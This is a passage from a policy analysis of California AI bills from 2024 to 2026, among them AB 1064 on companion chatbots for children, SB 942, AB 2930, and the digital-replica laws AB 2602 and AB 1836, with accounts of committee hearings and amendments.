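Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 dealt with those cases directly. The Judiciary Committee passed it and five of her other bills on 29 April 2025 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Bills Advance in Committee Hearings*, 2025). Her own Privacy Committee had considered AB 1064 a week earlier.

At that point the bill would have created a state board to sort AI products for children by risk. Amendments in May replaced the board with bans. By September the bill covered only companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or another close relationship. A company could not offer one to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging suicide, violence, drug use or disordered eating.

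Each version of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025) would have let a harmed child sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf. If a chatbot had encouraged a 14-year-old to stop eating and she had ended up in hospital, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty, and her parents could have sued to recover the family's losses. Under the final text, her parents would have had to show that the company broke the new rules and that this harmed her. Some earlier versions required only proof that the harm came from using a product the bill covered, which might have been easier to establish.

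The technology trade association CCIA and its allies criticized the bill's scope in *Floor Alert on CA AB 1064* (2025). They said its definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should have known were unreasonable. They also said it would violate children's First Amendment right to receive information, and compared it to the California law on violent video games that the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown v. EMA*.

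The bill's findings supported the opposing argument, that the bill regulated the design of a product rather than speech. They cited lawsuits over the deaths of two boys, aged 14 and 16, and blamed companies' decisions to simulate emotional intimacy. The argument seems more convincing for limits on designing a chatbot to act like a devoted friend than for bans on particular things it might tell a child, and much of the bill consisted of such bans.

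Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these chatbots altogether. The Legislature dropped the matter in January 2026 without overriding the veto. Families can still sue under ordinary tort law, and AB 316 stops the company they sue from blaming the chatbot.

### SB 942 and AB 2930

The committee had a more direct effect on SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, which it heard on the same day in July 2024 as SB 1047. The bill requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for checking whether the system created or altered an image, video or audio clip. Becker accepted the committee's amendments to the enforcement section at the hearing, and Newsom signed the bill that September. Under the final law, the Attorney General and local government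 lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation, but consumers cannot sue. The Legislature later delayed the law's start from January to August 2026.

AB 2930, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, would have required checks for discrimination in automated decision tools, the software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's summary of the session also lists AB 331, her earlier attempt from 2023, before Kalra was chair. AB 2930 passed the committee and the Assembly in 2024. Businesses objected to how many kinds of decision it covered, and in August Bauer-Kahan narrowed it to employment, but the session ended without a Senate floor vote. She returned to the subject with AB 1018, which the Judiciary Committee passed on the same day as AB 1064.

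## What did Kalra and the committee do about digital replicas?

Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas, AB 2602 and AB 1836, on 17 September 2024. Kalra wrote AB 2602, which limits what living people can sign away in a contract, but his committee never heard it. The committee heard AB 1836, Bauer-Kahan's bill on replicas of the dead, and passed it 9–0 with amendments.

### From the actors' strike to AB 2602

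AI was one of the main issues in the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, feared that studios would ask performers to accept digital replicas at the start of a job and then reuse the scans elsewhere without extra pay, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024). The deal that ended the strike generally required a performer's clear consent and a "reasonably specific description" of how the studio meant to use the replica. It did not cover some people who sell their voices, such as voice actors in audiobooks and video games.

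Kalra first took up digital replicas at the end of the 2023 session, by replacing the text of another of his bills, AB 459. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024) lists AB 459 as being in the Senate Rules Committee in April 2024, so the Assembly had almost certainly voted on it before the change, and that vote is not evidence of support for rules on replicas.

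Kalra started again in February 2024 with AB 2602, which SAG-AFTRA and the California Labor Federation sponsored. In his office's *Assemblymember Kalra, SAG-AFTRA Introduce New Bill on Generative AI in Performer Contracts*, he said voice actors "deserve the same legal safeguards" as actors with a union agreement.

The official history, copied in Plural Policy's *AB 2602* (2024), shows that the bill went to the Assembly's Labor and Privacy committees. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 11–0 on 2 July, the day Kalra chaired the SB 1047 hearing. Three other members of Kalra's committee (Isaac Bryan, Matt Haney and Tina McKinnor) were authors or co-authors of the bill, but none of them handled it in that committee.

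The first version of the bill was much broader than the law. It also covered clauses that let a company train generative AI on a performer's voice and likeness (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). It would have applied retroactively and required companies to notify performers in writing by 1 February 2025 that such clauses were unenforceable (LegiPlex). Kalra had dropped all of this by the Privacy Committee's hearing on 23 April.

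The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big studios, still complained that the bill would "override the recently concluded collective bargaining agreement". Kalra answered by copying terms from that agreement. Instead of having to "clearly define and detail" every use of a replica, a contract would only have to describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. The MPA, which had also worried about common post-production techniques, became neutral after further amendments, according to the Joint Policy Committee's *California Artificial Intelligence AI Performer Bills Summary* (2024). By July the Senate Judiciary Committee had no opposition on file. The final votes were 36–1 in the Senate and 73–0 in the Assembly.

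### When a contract clause fails

AB 2602 added section 927 to the Labor Code. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause in a contract for someone's personal or professional services is unenforceable if all three of these statements are true:

- The clause lets somebody create and use a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
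- It does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person did not have the kind of legal or union representation that the law requires.

Section 927 does not affect the clause if any of these conditions is false. A lawyer counts as representation only if they negotiated the replica rights for the person and the commercial terms appear clearly and conspicuously in a document that the person signed or initialled. A union counts only if it represents people who do that kind of work and its collective agreement expressly addresses digital replicas.

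Suppose a voice actor records a part in a video game. The contract lets the studio use the actor's voice, "actual or simulated", in any medium forever. (Kalra's office gave the Privacy Committee a real clause much like this, which applied "throughout the universe and in perpetuity".) In 2026 the studio clones the voice for an unrelated game instead of hiring the actor again. Whether section 927 blocks the clause depends on who represented the actor:

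| Representation | This vague clause | A clause that describes the new use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| An agent, or a lawyer who did not negotiate replica rights | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| A lawyer who negotiated replica rights, with clear signed terms | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| A union whose agreement covers digital replicas | Enforceable | Enforceable |

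There is also an exception for vague clauses, which survive if the studio's use is consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original recording. The studio could probably use the clone to fix a few lines in the first game, but a sequel with the same character is harder to judge. Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* reads the exception as saving clauses with broad descriptions as well as those with none. A studio could go further and argue that every use is consistent with a contract that allows everything. A court might well reject that reading because it would leave very little of the rule, but the text doesn't rule it out.

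Section 927 sets no penalty and gives the actor no damages. The studio can't rely on the clause for a new performance recorded since 1 January 2025, but the rest of the contract stands. The law also appears to apply to clauses in older contracts. Privacy Committee staff thought this would survive a constitutional challenge, partly because people who signed a generic clause about a "simulated" voice probably did not expect it to make the performer obsolete.

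### Kalra on AI and work

When Newsom signed AB 2602, Kalra said it "strikes the right balance between industry progress" and performers' rights to their "digital self and livelihood". The statement appears in his office's *Assemblymember Kalra's AB 2602 to Protect Performers from Digital AI Replicas Signed*. He had used similar language about SB 1047. Earlier in the year he had said AB 2602 would make sure performers "maintain a seat at the table".

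Under the law, studios can still replace an actor with a replica, and the state doesn't set a price for it. The law gives the actor a better chance to understand the deal and bargain over it.

The signing announcement overstated the law when it said that AB 2602 ensures performers "are represented by either a lawyer or union representative". An actor can still sign away replica rights without representation if the clause is specific enough, or with a lawyer even if the clause is vague. Privacy Committee staff made a similar mistake, writing that even specific clauses would be unenforceable without representation.

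The law also applies outside entertainment, so it is broader than its publicity suggests. A lecturer could use it, for example, if their college wanted an avatar to teach next year's course. Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the Labor Federation, called the law "a model for how we should be regulating AI in all industries".

### AB 1836 before the committee

California has let the heirs of dead celebrities control the commercial use of their names, voices and likenesses since 1984, but the law exempted films, songs and other creative works. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836* (2024) describes a 1999 attempt to change this, when Fred Astaire's widow and the Screen Actors Guild backed a bill that for a time covered digitally altered performances. The studios' association said this would hold back new technology, and the provision was removed. The 2024 bill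 took up the question again. By then, George Carlin's estate had sued, and settled with, a company that used AI to make a fake hour-long comedy special in his name.

The Privacy Committee narrowed the bill in April 2024 to replicas that an ordinary person could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness. It also added exemptions for uses such as news, satire and biography, but only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protected them. Members of the Judiciary Committee spent much of their hearing on 30 April trying to work out that phrase's legal effect.

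Shari Belafonte asked members to protect the legacy of her father, the singer Harry Belafonte. Doug Mirell, a lawyer who testified alongside her, named five films whose makers had sought an estate's permission to use a dead actor's voice or likeness. He said the bill would require only what studios already did.

According to CalMatters' transcript, Elizabeth Shilkin of the MPA wanted the committee to protect free speech by deleting the reference to the First Amendment. Bill Essayli, a Republican then on the committee, said he couldn't believe this was the amendment the studios were seeking. Shilkin explained that a court would have to give the words some meaning, so a filmmaker would need to win a constitutional argument before using any exemption. She said no producer would risk $150 million on those terms.

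Bauer-Kahan replied that she had added the section because the studios had asked for clarity. She wanted the courts to define terms such as parody, and expected them to throw out weak lawsuits early. Another speaker argued that even news should not get a blanket exemption, citing a 1977 Supreme Court case in which a human cannonball successfully sued a television station for showing his act on the news.

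Shilkin had the better argument about the drafting. A filmmaker doesn't need a state law to permit a use that the Constitution already protects, so an exemption limited to those uses adds almost no protection and gives judges another question to decide.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the whole approach. Corynne McSherry, its legal director, said that California's publicity rights were already very broad and that the independent creators she advised could not afford lawyers. An online platform might take down their work at the first threat of a lawsuit, even if the work was legal. She also pointed out that heirs can sell or license a property right, so the person deciding how to use a dead singer's voice might not be a relative.

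McKinnor took offence at McSherry's suggestion that heirs wanted to extract more money. Kalra also defended the families, saying that "caring about their property rights is important, too" and that the industry wanted to use replicas for profit. This defence answered the complaint about money better than McSherry's other points, since a sincere family can still threaten a creator who has done nothing wrong.

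The committee passed the bill 9–0, with three members not voting, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1836* (2024). Bauer-Kahan said the committee's amendments clarified the First Amendment language. The text published two days later kept the phrase that worried the MPA. It no longer described the exempted uses as "fair use", although she may have made that change shortly before the hearing.

The Senate Judiciary Committee resolved the dispute. According to its *AB 1836* (2024), Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the phrase and to rewrite the exemption for biographical works to expressly allow some fiction. These changes gave the MPA the amendment it had sought from Kalra's committee but did little for the EFF, because heirs could still sell the new right and creators could still be sued over it.

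### What filmmakers can do under AB 1836

The final text, in the California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024), requires consent from whoever controls a dead celebrity's rights before anyone produces or distributes a replica of that person in a film, show or sound recording. The rule lasts for 70 years after the death. Nobody needs consent for:

- news, public affairs or sports coverage
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody
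- a documentary, historical or biographical portrayal, unless its makers intend it to pass for a genuine recording and it does
- a fleeting or incidental use
- an advertisement for any of these works

Otherwise, the rights holder can sue for $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Heirs and licensees must first register their claim with the Secretary of State, and they can't recover damages for anything that happened before they registered.

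At the hearing, Dixon asked for an example of a film that might get into trouble. Shilkin mentioned *Forrest Gump*, which altered footage of Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon to make them appear to meet its fictional hero. A little later, Dixon said, "I'm more confused than ever." A similar film made today would probably qualify as a historical portrayal with some fiction in it. A new *Star Wars* film starring a replica of Peter Cushing, who died in 1994, would need his estate's consent until 2064. James Dean died in 1955, so the rule stopped applying to him in 2025.

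AB 1836 covers anyone whose voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, although the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Governor Newsom Signs AB 1836 to Protect Deceased Performers from AI Exploitation* (2024) presents the law as a protection for artists. As of May 2026, AI Law Wiki's *California AB 1836* listed no major litigation over the law.

### Election deepfakes and later bills

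The committee heard another bill on fake images that day, AB 2839 by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, which restricted deceptive AI content about elections. Pellerin accepted committee amendments to the definition of deceptive content, but Bauer-Kahan thought the bill still went too far. She recalled an attack ad in which an actress, filmed from behind, played her taking bribes. She said the ad was false but protected by the First Amendment, and that AB 2839 might ban the same scene if a campaign made it with AI. She suggested limiting the bill to digital replicas that viewers could not tell from the real person. Newsom signed AB 2839 in September, and a federal judge blocked most of it the next month in *Kohls v. Bonta* on free speech grounds.

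AB 2602 and AB 1836 do little for a living person whose voice a stranger clones without a contract. Senator Angelique Ashby has tried to address this in three successive years. Her SB 970 stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2024. SB 11 passed the Senate 38–0 and reached the Assembly Privacy Committee in July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 11* (2025). SB 1111 passed the Senate 36–0 and reached the same committee in June 2026. It would add digital replicas to the state's right of publicity and its criminal laws on false impersonation, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1111* (2026).
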